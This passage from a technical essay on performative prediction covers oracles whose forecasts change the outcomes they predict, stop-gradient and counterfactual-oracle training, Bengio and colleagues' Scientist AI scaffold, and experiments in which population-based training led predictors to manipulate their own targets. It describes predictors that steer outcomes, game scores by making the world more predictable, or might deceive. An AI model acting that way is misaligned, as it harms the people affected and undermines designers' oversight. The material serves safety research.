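In one of their toy examples, an agent ignores its effect on a variable but still responds to the variable's value. The agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the objective is calculated as if the person stayed put, the agent takes the long way round. It still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient raises its report when a recession causes more defaults, but it gains nothing from causing defaults itself.

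### The identifiability problem

Even a designer who can run any experiment may be unable to measure a path-specific objective. But measurement is easy with a single forecast, because the lender can publish p̄ for some firms, observe how many default, and calculate what any other report would have scored against those defaults.

The difficulty begins when one variable lies on both a kept path and an excluded one. Suppose the lender also earns a fee on each new loan a firm receives, provided that the firm survives. The lender is happy for the forecast to raise fees by making creditors more willing to lend, but not by changing whether firms default. Creditors' confidence affects both the loan and the default. Computing the objective therefore requires knowing both whether a firm would receive a loan after one report and whether the same firm would survive after another. No experiment can show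 this, because each firm's creditors read only one report.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the effects in their many-step tasks have this problem. A designer can calculate them in a simulation, or estimate them with further assumptions. They suggest three approximations for the delicate variable:

- predict how it would develop under a trusted policy, such as an older credit-rating formula
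- predict it from the way it usually changes
- hold it at its initial value

These estimates may be inaccurate, which would make the forecast worse. Each still removes the incentive to steer the outcome, because none gives the system's action a path to the value used in the objective.

### What value the outcome is held at

The formula f(p̄) lets us compare designs that otherwise look unrelated. Each design scores the report as if the default rate were fixed, but they differ in the value at which they fix it. The table adds the weaker firm from earlier, which has f(p) = 0.5 + 0.4p and a 60% default rate when nobody reads a forecast.

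| Default rate used in training | Report, main firm | Defaults after publication | Report, weaker firm | Defaults after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate when nobody reads a forecast (counterfactual oracle) | 0.3 | 22% | 0.6 | 74% |
| Rate after a fixed reference report of 0.2 | 0.18 | 17.2% | 0.58 | 73.2% |
| Rate after the current report (stop-gradient) | 0.167 | 16.7% | 0.833 | 83.3% |
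| Not held fixed (ordinary score) | 0 | 10% | 1 | 90% |

Retraining amounts to updating the reference report each round, whereas the counterfactual oracle keeps its reference fixed. The lender starts with any reference p̄, publishes f(p̄), and uses f(p̄) as the next reference. If the reports converge, the report equals its reference and is therefore self-consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues set two conditions on the default. It must not depend on anything the action affects, since that would restore the incentive. It must also not depend on the system's current policy, or the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply. A stop-gradient meets the first condition within each update, because training treats the default rate as a constant. It fails the second because the rate changes whenever the report does, so retraining needs its own conditions for convergence.

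In decoupled approval, a similar earlier proposal, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and receives feedback on the other. A lender could draw 0.28 and 0.32 from a slightly random forecaster, publish 0.28, and score 0.32 against what happens to the firm. The 0.32 report did not influence the firm's creditors, so its score does not reward calming them. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this kind of method for non-differentiable scores.

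### Influence without an aim

A stop-gradient removes only the reward for changing the default rate. Creditors still read the forecast, and the rate still changes. The main firm's default rate falls from 30% without a forecast to 16.7%, a larger change than the counterfactual oracle produces.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is enough for safety only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. This sense of the word is unrelated to performative stability. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since most people withstand pressures from many directions. But stability is hard to prove, even though a single bad case is enough to disprove it. In their simulation of a content recommender,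 users' preferences drifted even without an incentive to change them.

The weaker firm is such a bad case. The first published forecast of 0.6 raises the default rate to 74%. The lender then refits and publishes 0.74, which alarms creditors further, and the cycle repeats until both the forecast and the default rate reach 83.3%. Training did not reward any of these extra defaults. The counterfactual oracle does less harm here because it never learns from the panic its forecasts cause.

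This weakens the case for treating a self-consistent report as safe. Treutlein and Hudson accept that the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence. Among oracles that can influence the outcome, they prefer those with a stop-gradient, because such an oracle reports what it believes and does not choose between self-consistent reports to serve a goal. They suggest it could be safer if the only self-consistent report is harmless. Both firms have only one self-consistent report. Publishing it prevents defaults for the main firm, but the lender would do better to publish nothing for the weaker firm.

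## Choosing between several self-consistent answers

If the reaction curve crosses the diagonal more than once, several reports are self-consistent, and which one the forecaster picks also determines what happens, even if the forecaster has no reward for steering.

In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that predicts share prices. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. Ideally the oracle would choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but then its designers would have to give it the right values. Avoiding that problem was one reason for building a system that only answers questions.

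### A startup with three true forecasts

Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a confident answer brings in more money and effort. If nobody receives an answer, the probability of success is 0.4. The reaction curve, which here gives the probability of success instead of default, is

f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

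The product subtracted from p is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so those three reports are self-consistent. The last column of the table assumes that the oracle repeatedly publishes a report, observes the success rate of similar startups, and publishes that rate as its next report.

| Report p | Probability of success f(p) | Expected Brier score | Where retraining ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
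| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.22 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.9 |

An accurate report p has an expected Brier score of −p(1 − p), so 0.8 scores worse than 0.1 and 0.9, which tie even though the chance of success is 10% after one and 90% after the other. If the optimistic report were 0.88 instead of 0.9, its score would be −0.106, and the pessimistic report would score higher, at −0.09. Rubi and Johannes worry about an oracle that chooses among accurate reports by picking the most predictable future, because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

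Another proper score could break the tie, but only for reasons unrelated to the founder. The report of 0.9 does better under the exponential score described earlier, and 0.1 does better under its mirror image.

Retraining leads to one of the three answers depending on where it starts, without comparing them. It ends at 0.1 from any start below 0.8 and at 0.9 from any start above 0.8. If it starts at exactly 0.8, it stays there, but the curve's slope at that point is about 1.17, so any small error grows. An oracle first trained while nobody read its forecasts would start at 0.4 and end at 0.1. Publishing its forecasts would have cut the success rate from 40% to 10%, although nothing in its training rewarded failure.

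### When the starting point stops mattering

Retraining converges to the same forecast wherever it starts if the reaction curve is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, divides the outcome into a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the forecast. For the main firm, these are 0.1 and 0.4p.

Hardt also shows how to control stronger feedback by adding a penalty of δ times the squared forecast to the loss. Each new forecast is then the observed average divided by 1 + δ. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it one minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds 1.2 more because the platform promotes the video. Without a penalty, the forecasts grow without limit. If δ is 1, they settle at 1.25 minutes, but people watch for 2.5. The forecasts are inaccurate, but they still rank videos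 by quality. A designer who knows the strength of the feedback can use Hardt's formula to recover the original stable forecast, unless that strength is exactly 1.

Adding the same penalty in the startup example would amount to choosing between the answers. With δ at just 0.01, the crossings near 0.8 and 0.9 disappear, and retraining from any start ends slightly below 0.1. A penalty on the squared distance from 1, with δ at about 0.17, would remove the pessimistic answer instead. Designers often add penalties of this kind to stop a model from fitting noise in its data, and they could decide the startup's future this way without realising it.

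### Valid predictors are easy to find

Perdomo's efficient method, which works for any reaction curve, finds predictions that pass a chosen list of accuracy tests. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Existing algorithms keep average errors small in this game. Investors are no harder to predict than the worst possible opponent, so the same algorithms work for them.

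One such algorithm, K29, tests a candidate forecast by adding up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. The total is positive if such forecasts have been too low and negative if they have been too high. K29 searches for a forecast that makes the total zero. After n rounds, the forecaster has n prediction rules, and it picks one at random whenever it needs a forecast. The remaining average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

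For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proves that passing suitable tests also makes a predictor performatively stable under squared error. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that any no-regret learning algorithm converges to a stable mixture of models, without assuming anything about how people react. Finding a single stable model instead of a mixture is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution.

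None of these guarantees determines which valid predictor the forecaster will find. In the startup case, an oracle could always report 0.1, always report 0.9, or choose between them by tossing a coin. All three policies pass every test because the success rate always matches the report. Randomising therefore turns three valid answers into infinitely many. Even K29's first forecast depends on a convention. With no past errors to balance, it predicts 1, the end of the range it checks first.

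Perdomo gives an example of how badly a valid predictor can score. An event has probability p + 0.01 if the reported probability p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single report is accurate, but a forecaster that randomises between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that changes smoothly with the forecast. Its expected Brier score is about −0.25, which is about the lowest any forecast can get here. Reporting 0 or 1 would give an expected score of −0.01.

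Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must also steer outcomes. This is a fair criticism of judging predictors by accuracy tests alone, but steering for a better score would not settle the choice here, because the reports 0 and 1 have the same score, even though reporting 0 makes the event almost impossible and reporting 1 makes it almost certain.

### Separating the prediction from the release

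In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep this choice out of the predictor. They train a predictor, Q, to approximate the probabilities that follow from fixed data and prior beliefs. They treat the report that people will read as a separate variable, which someone sets from outside.

The predictor then answers hypothetical questions about that variable. If the founder's report were 0.4, the correct probability of success would be 0.31. If it were 0.9, the correct probability would be 0.9. Each question has one correct answer, so the training target is unique even though the curve has three self-consistent points.

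Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a report q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed report = q))

where y is the event and x is the available information. This is the condition f(q) = q again, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction curve. If several reports satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm.

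If no report satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release one that approximately minimises the residual, the gap between the condition's two sides. Under the government's rescue rule, a report of 0.5 has the smallest residual, 0.5, and leads to certain survival. A report of 0.49 has a residual of 0.51 and leads to certain default. Approximate minimisation could select either report, so the size of the residual is a poor guide to a report's consequences.

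The Scaffold can also withhold a report if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too far above the odds with no answer. Suppose the designers count the startup's failure as the harm, although Bengio and colleagues have much graver events in mind. With no answer, the odds of failure are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A report of 0.1 raises them to 9, six times as high, while a report of 0.9 lowers them to 1/9, so the Scaffold would release 0.9.

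In an influence diagram, releasing the report is a second decision with its own utility. If that utility depends on harm, a path runs from the released report through the outcome to the utility, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence the outcome. The designers add this incentive deliberately, in code they can inspect. Bengio and colleagues also require consequence-invariant training, so that the predictor is not rewarded for the consequences of a release.

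Auditing the release code matters because a record of accurate forecasts cannot show whether the forecasts were chosen to steer the outcome. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a position moves one step left or right each turn, and forecasting any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a move to the right makes that the true probability. A selector could report 3/4 whenever the position is left of some target and 1/4 whenever it is right of it. Starting 20 steps away, the position would reach the target in 40 turns on average, and every forecast would have been correct.

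### Reporting a set fixed by a rule

Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle publishes the set C. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C is too weak. The one-value sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, and the useless answer "between 0 and 1" always satisfies it.

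The stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who reads "0.1 or 0.9" might settle on 0.9 and act as if that were the whole report. A set is strongly self-consistent if every such reading leads to a probability in the set, and every probability in the set results from some reading:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ is any subset of C, including the empty set, which represents having no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set for the startup therefore contains 0.4.

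Several sets may qualify, but one of them is contained in all the others. Heitzig calls this the least fixed point and proposes that the oracle report it. It exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies because adding values to a report can only add possible readings. For the startup, the oracle can build it up from nothing:

1. With no answer, the probability of success is 0.40, so the set must include 0.40.
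2. An investor who adopts 0.40 makes the probability 0.31, so the set must include that too.
3. Adopting 0.31 leads to 0.23, and keeping both 0.40 and 0.31 in mind leads to 0.27.
4. The oracle continues until no reading leads to a new value, and includes any limits that the values approach.

The third step depends on how investors respond to a range. Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles them and moves the probability of success back towards 0.4. On a fine grid of probabilities, the result includes every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus sparse, separate values up to 0.40. The result excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below 0.8 and moves towards 0.1, much as retraining does.

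An "even-handed" variant starts with the no-answer probability and all the self-consistent single reports, then adds whatever else it needs. For the startup, it gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Suppose that the curve for single reports is continuous and never slopes downwards. Suppose also that the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to the individual values in it, which Heitzig calls the no-overshoot condition. The smallest strongly self-consistent interval then runs from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent report that retraining would reach if it started at that probability.

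This connects the counterfactual oracle with the stop-gradient. The table applies the theorem to the two firms and the startup, assuming the no-overshoot condition holds in each case.

| Case | Probability with no answer | Where retraining ends | Reported interval | Probability after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main firm, default | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.167 to 0.3 | 0.167 to 0.22 |
| Weaker firm, default | 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.6 to 0.833 | 0.74 to 0.833 |
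| Startup, success | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.31 |

Each interval has the counterfactual oracle's report at one end and, at the other, the point where training with a stop-gradient would settle if it started from that report. The intervals in the last column are narrower because the no-answer probability applies only to people who disregard the report.

An interval that extends only to the *nearest* stable answer can fail to contain the true probability. If the startup had a 60% chance of success if no answer were given, the nearest stable answer would be 0.9. An investor who read "0.6 to 0.9" and settled on 0.6 would then make the true probability 0.54, which is outside the interval.

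### Who sets the rule

Each approach still depends on a choice somebody made. Under ordinary retraining, that choice is the first report, though probably nobody thought of it as a choice. Bengio and colleagues put it in the criteria for release, which someone has to write. They acknowledge that they have not settled what should count as harm, and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Rubi and Johannes raised a similar difficulty, but here the judgement is written in code that people can read and dispute.

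Heitzig's rule needs no definition of harm, treats success and failure alike, and leaves the oracle nothing to select. But the designer must still choose between the least set and the even-handed set, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. In the startup example, publishing the least set leads to a 22% chance of success and publishing the even-handed set leads to 41%, under Heitzig's formula for how investors react to a range.

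Making that choice once, in public, for all future questions is much safer than letting a capable system choose case by case, but the answers can still cause harm. Under the interval rule, the published range raises the weaker firm's default rate from 60% to at least 74%. A Scaffold that counted default as harm might withhold that range. Heitzig suggests that the set could serve as the Scaffold's neutral tie-breaker, but notes that a Scaffold releases a single output, not a set.

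### Reports nobody has made

Unlike the other two approaches, Perdomo's method doesn't require the whole reaction curve, because it learns from the outcomes of the reports it makes. Heitzig lists how to learn the curve as an open question, since we observe outcomes only for reports that people actually read. An oracle that retrains from 0.4 down to 0.1 has no outcomes for reports near 0.9, so its records would be the same whether or not the curve crossed the diagonal there.

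Hardt offers a shortcut when the reaction is a straight line. The lender that began at 0.3 moved to 0.22 and then 0.188. The second change is 0.4 times the first, so the slope is 0.4 and the intercept is 0.22 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.1. The lender can then go directly to the stable prediction of 1/6 without further retraining. The shortcut fails for the startup because its reaction is curved. Its first three reports are 0.4, 0.308 and 0.227, and the same calculation gives a stable report of −0.39, which is not a probability.

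Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to learn general causal mechanisms from past data and apply them to new reports. They suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its outcome, then adding the results to the training data. These examples could teach a system that forecasts have effects, but they may not teach it much about how investors would respond to an unusually confident forecast.

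Uncertainty about the curve can also make the Scaffold miss a self-consistent answer. Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to Heitzig's curve and to another on which a report of 0.9 leads to a 50% chance of success. Its estimate for that report is 0.7, so the Scaffold would not identify 0.9 as self-consistent, even if Heitzig's curve were the true one. Randomly varying the published forecasts, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend for estimating their effects, would help reduce this uncertainty, but the oracle would then have to publish some numbers that don't match its own estimates.

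An oracle that reports sets of values needs to know even more. Ten possible values form 1,024 sets, counting the empty one, and the oracle must predict the reaction to each. The interval theorem requires only the reactions to single reports along the path from the no-answer probability, but it relies on the no-overshoot condition, which fails in Heitzig's own model of the investors.

The interval also depends on the starting probability, which is the startup's chance of success with no answer. If that chance were 0.79, the theorem would give an interval from 0.10 to 0.79. If it were 0.81, the interval would run from 0.81 to 0.90. An estimate based on 1,000 startups whose founders received no answer would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 0.79 from 0.81.

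### Acting on a wide interval

An investor who reads "0.10 to 0.90" still has to decide whether to invest. A cautious investor might plan for 0.10 and an eager one for 0.90, and if all the investors settle on the same one of these figures, it comes true. Reporting the range therefore leaves the choice to the readers rather than the oracle, which seems better because it is their money and the founder's company. But the outcome may then depend on whoever summarises the report first. If a newspaper quoted the midpoint and investors adopted it, the chance of success would be 42%.

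Strong self-consistency also assumes that all readers adopt the same part of the answer. Real investors may narrow it down in different ways, and the definition does not guarantee that the result will still be in the set. The least set for the startup consists of scattered points, so a mixed reaction could easily produce a result that falls between them.

A wide interval is more useful when there is a safe default. Heitzig suggests using sets in guardrails, which decide whether a system may release an answer. A guardrail could release the answer if even the highest probability of harm in the range is acceptable, and otherwise withhold it or refer it to a person. Greater uncertainty would then lead to more caution. Investors in the startup have no such default, because acting on the low end of the range reduces the startup's chance of success to 10%.

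## How the incentive can return through training and generalisation

If a forecaster learns only from unread forecasts, the diagram of its training objective has no path from its report through default to its score. But the diagram covers only the comparison of one report with one recorded outcome. The lender also decides which records to collect, which version of the forecaster to keep and how to set up the training, and it may base those decisions on what happened after creditors read earlier reports. The forecaster may also have learned a rule that agrees with the score on every training record but departs from it once people read the forecasts. In either case, the forecaster can steer defaults even though the lender drew the diagram correctly.

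### Paths outside the diagram of one update

A fuller diagram includes the later stages, and the path test applies to it as before.

| Stage of training | Path to check | Does the diagram admit an incentive on default? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting to defaults already on record | none from the report to default | No |
| Refitting each year to defaults that followed earlier reports | report → default → next year's data → next year's report | Only if next year's score also counts |
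| Keeping the version that scored best after publication | version → report → default → score | Yes |
| Ranking forecasters over several rounds | report → creditors → later defaults → ranking | Yes |

Refitting alone creates feedback without an incentive, because each fit is scored only on its own errors. If the lender judged each forecaster by its total score over ten years, the feedback path would reach a utility node.

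Choosing between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, can also reward steering, though less obviously. Suppose the lender has trained on unread forecasts, so no gradient rewarded steering, and has saved three checkpoints that give forecasts of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 for the firm in the main example. On further unread cases, the 0.30 checkpoint scores best. If the lender instead publishes each checkpoint's forecasts for a trial period, the expected scores are −0.166, −0.178 and −0.191, so the 0.26 checkpoint does best because its forecast calms creditors most. With 1,000 firms per checkpoint, the lender would prefer it to the 0.30 checkpoint about 94% of the time.

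One such choice moves the report only slightly. The effect builds up if the lender starts each year's training from the model it chose the year before and trains too briefly to bring the report back to 0.30. After enough years, the report could fall to 0, the performative optimum.

Rubi and Johannes describe an easily missed way for a counterfactual oracle's answers to influence the outcomes used to score it. After an erasure the staff still want an answer, so somebody rephrases the question and publishes the reply. Suppose this happens after half of all erasures, and the oracle gives the same report p both times. The default rate in the scored cases is then halfway between 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.4p, and training settles at p = 0.25 instead of 0.3. No arrow runs from the erased report to default, because nobody read that report. The path appears only when we treat the whole model as the decision,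 since its parameters determine both answers and creditors read one of them.

### Experiments with an outer loop

Many training set-ups have an inner loop that adjusts a model's parameters and an outer loop that compares several models and adjusts how they learn. Researchers call this meta-learning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether adding an outer loop could make a predictor change the world it was predicting. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

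"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Ordinary supervised learning relies on hiding an incentive. A model would score better if it memorised the test set, so its designers keep the test set away from it.

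In their test for supervised learning, a predictor guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero on the next step, and therefore predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but reduces the error on the next step by more than that if the other number normally varies enough. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes the inflated guess.

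Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It copies parameters as well as training settings, so it can directly spread a tendency to make inflated predictions. They ranked the learners by their loss on the last step before each replacement, so a learner that had just made its own next target easier to predict looked like a better predictor. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss function was unchanged.

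A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. The plain algorithm again passed, but population-based training often produced cooperation, even when the replacements happened after every step.

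The lookahead of the outer loop cannot fully explain that result, since a one-step interval has no later steps. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploited a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is therefore receiving the benefit. They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, again counting only immediate reward and with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Most of its data on each action came from steps that followed the same action, so cooperation and defection looked about equally good. In the diagram of a single step, no path runs from the current move to the previous one. The learner behaved as if there were one because its data did not separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which it usually took that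 action.

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A lender with ten forecasters and ten separate groups of creditors could rotate the forecasters among the groups each year. If one forecaster's predictions calmed its creditors, another forecaster would then take over that group and benefit in the next ranking. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

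### Drift in a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the system predicts which type of article the user will click and puts an article of that type at the top, and the user clicks something. Users become more interested in whatever topic they see at the top, and they use the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by narrowing those tastes or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

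With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Since an accurate recommender might change its users more anyway, Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not work in this experiment.

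Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation with path-specific objectives, which ignore the effects of a decision along chosen causal paths. They did not mind the recommender winning loyal users by serving them well, but they did not want it to have a reason to change users' interests. They therefore altered the score that decides which recommenders to copy, so that it counted the clicks users would have made if their interests had developed independently of the recommender. They tried three versions of those interests:

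- the interests users started with
- the interests they would have developed under random recommendations
- a simple forecast in which each user's favourite topic slowly gains ground

All three slowed the drift in interests, with almost no loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. The results also help to explain why context swapping failed earlier. It slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate in the end, and by then interests had drifted further than with no remedy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each recommender returns to the same copy of the environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

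Some drift remained under every method, including random recommendations, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics and so changes their interests more, even if nothing rewards it for this. Drift alone is therefore weak evidence of an incentive. The comparison between training with and without the path is much better evidence, and it favours Krueger and colleagues' explanation. Both sets of experiments used small networks in environments designed to contain the feedback. They show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, but not how often this happens in commercial systems or large language models.

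### Consequence-invariant training

These leaks suggest a general rule against selecting predictors by what happens after deployment. Bengio and colleagues require this in their design for a "Scientist AI", which develops the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In consequence-invariant training, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing checkpoints must not favour a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to consequences the designers predict or want, as well as those they observe.

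The lender could still choose between its three checkpoints by testing them on records it set aside before training, but it could not use their scores from the trial period or run population-based training on live results. It could add the defaults that followed its published forecasts to the dataset for a later training run, where they would count as ordinary evidence about how creditors behave. The rule also allows a predictor to learn to forecast the effects of its own reports. Training may penalise a wrong forecast of what would happen if the lender published 0.3, but it must not favour a predictor because publishing its forecast leads to an outcome that is easier to predict.

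This rule is hard for a business to follow. A lender would normally replace a forecaster whose published forecasts turned out badly. A company that keeps its most successful product is running a slow outer loop, even if its engineers follow the rule within each training run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. They consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all the probabilities the predictor started with. If σ is such a relabelling, Q a predictor and J the training objective, they require

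J(σQ) = J(Q)

where σQ is the predictor obtained by relabelling Q's questions in the same way. The training updates must treat Q and σQ alike too. An objective that preferred one future to an equally probable alternative would fail this test, because swapping the two futures would change the value of J.

In Bengio and colleagues' example, a position moves left or right with whatever probability the predictor announces, within limits. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling. A predictor unchanged by the swap cannot draw the position from every starting point to a target 20 steps to the right, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the mirror-image target on the left. It could still hold the position at the centre, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They acknowledge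 that the formal property is hard to check from a system's outputs, and that they have not settled exactly how it relates to the informal rule.

### The safety bound and its assumptions

Removing the reward for steering does not prevent training from producing a predictor that steers by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this for severe harms. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind their guardrail, which withholds answers that look harmful, would still raise the odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system never answered. They then sort all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. Two quantities matter:

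- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts.
- C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band and training multiplies this by no more than 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The proof only averages over the bands, so the argument depends mainly on whether C and R are small.

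The case for a small R is that these harms require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine their predictor vetting a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

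The assumption that errors are independent seems wrong for a neural network, in which one shared bias can produce thousands of errors at once. A forecaster that slightly underrates every risk would err in the same direction for every firm, and a predictor that underrates the harm of flattery could approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that dangerous predictors would be much more common if the harmful errors lay in directions where the training loss barely changes.

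The limit on C is an assumption of the theorem. Consequence-invariance makes it more plausible by removing any training signal towards dangerous predictors, but training could still favour them by accident if a feature it rewards happened to correlate with danger. Consequence-invariance is meant to exclude methods like the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' tests, which copied the learners that had changed their own targets. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumptions by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

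The bound also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people misusing accurate forecasts, several predictors influencing one another, or agents built on top of the predictor. It assumes that an ideal predictor trained on the same data would be safe to deploy behind the guardrail. It also largely excludes ordinary performative harm, because a single forecast can alarm one firm's creditors without any coordinated pattern of errors.

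### Several rules that fit the same records

A predictor can also steer because its training never determined what it should do when people read its answers. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records of outcomes that its own predictions did not affect. Many rules fit such records equally well. A forecaster that understands creditors well and is trained on unread forecasts might learn to predict what happens if nobody reads the report, to report a belief that allows for readers, or to report whatever will score best. All three rules give 0.3 for the main firm throughout training. Once creditors read the forecasts, the first still gives 0.3, the second gives the self-consistent 1/6 and the third gives 0.

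Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and "consequence-aware" otherwise. They consider a consequence-blind oracle the safest kind, but think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely.

Training might also fail to reveal other differences in what an oracle optimises. It might optimise its performance on only the current question, or on all the questions it will ever answer. In the second case, an oracle that maximised its total accuracy would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would have an incentive to get people to stop asking. An oracle whose objective included the accuracy of its past forecasts might use later answers to make those forecasts come true. Even an oracle that optimises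 for one question at a time might treat its choice as evidence of what its past and future copies do, and give up some accuracy now in the expectation that they will do the same for it.

Training might favour the more honest rules. To find the best-scoring report, a forecaster must work out the probabilities and then calculate how to exploit them in its report. When nobody reads the prediction, this extra calculation never changes the answer, so training that is biased towards simple solutions may never produce it. Rubi and Johannes find this plausible, and also think that forecasters may care about one question at a time by default. Both points are encouraging, but they depend on how training tends to behave, not on the objective.

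*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar argument about large language models, which learn to predict text that already exists. This training neither encourages nor discourages allowing for the effects of their own predictions. But the text includes many examples of people, and some of earlier models, reasoning about how a forecast will change the outcome it forecasts, so a language model could learn to do the same. It might apply this reasoning only once, which for the main firm would mean assuming that creditors had read 0.3 and reporting 0.22. It might instead repeat the reasoning until it reached a self-consistent report, doing in a single calculation what annual refitting does over several years. It might also choose whichever report made the outcome easiest to predict.

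The paper considers asking such a model only about times in its past, which its answers cannot affect, but this works only if the model knows the date. Another option is to ask it to imagine a world where people ignore a powerful predictor. But people rarely ignore useful forecasts, so the model may infer that something strange has happened there, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and predict accordingly.

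These possibilities arise only for systems that represent what forecasts are and who reads them, which excludes a small credit model whose only inputs are a firm's accounts.

### Honest answers and answers that pass inspection

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to prove a limit on what better feedback can achieve. They study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. They show that the two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, which makes rewarding correct answers look promising.

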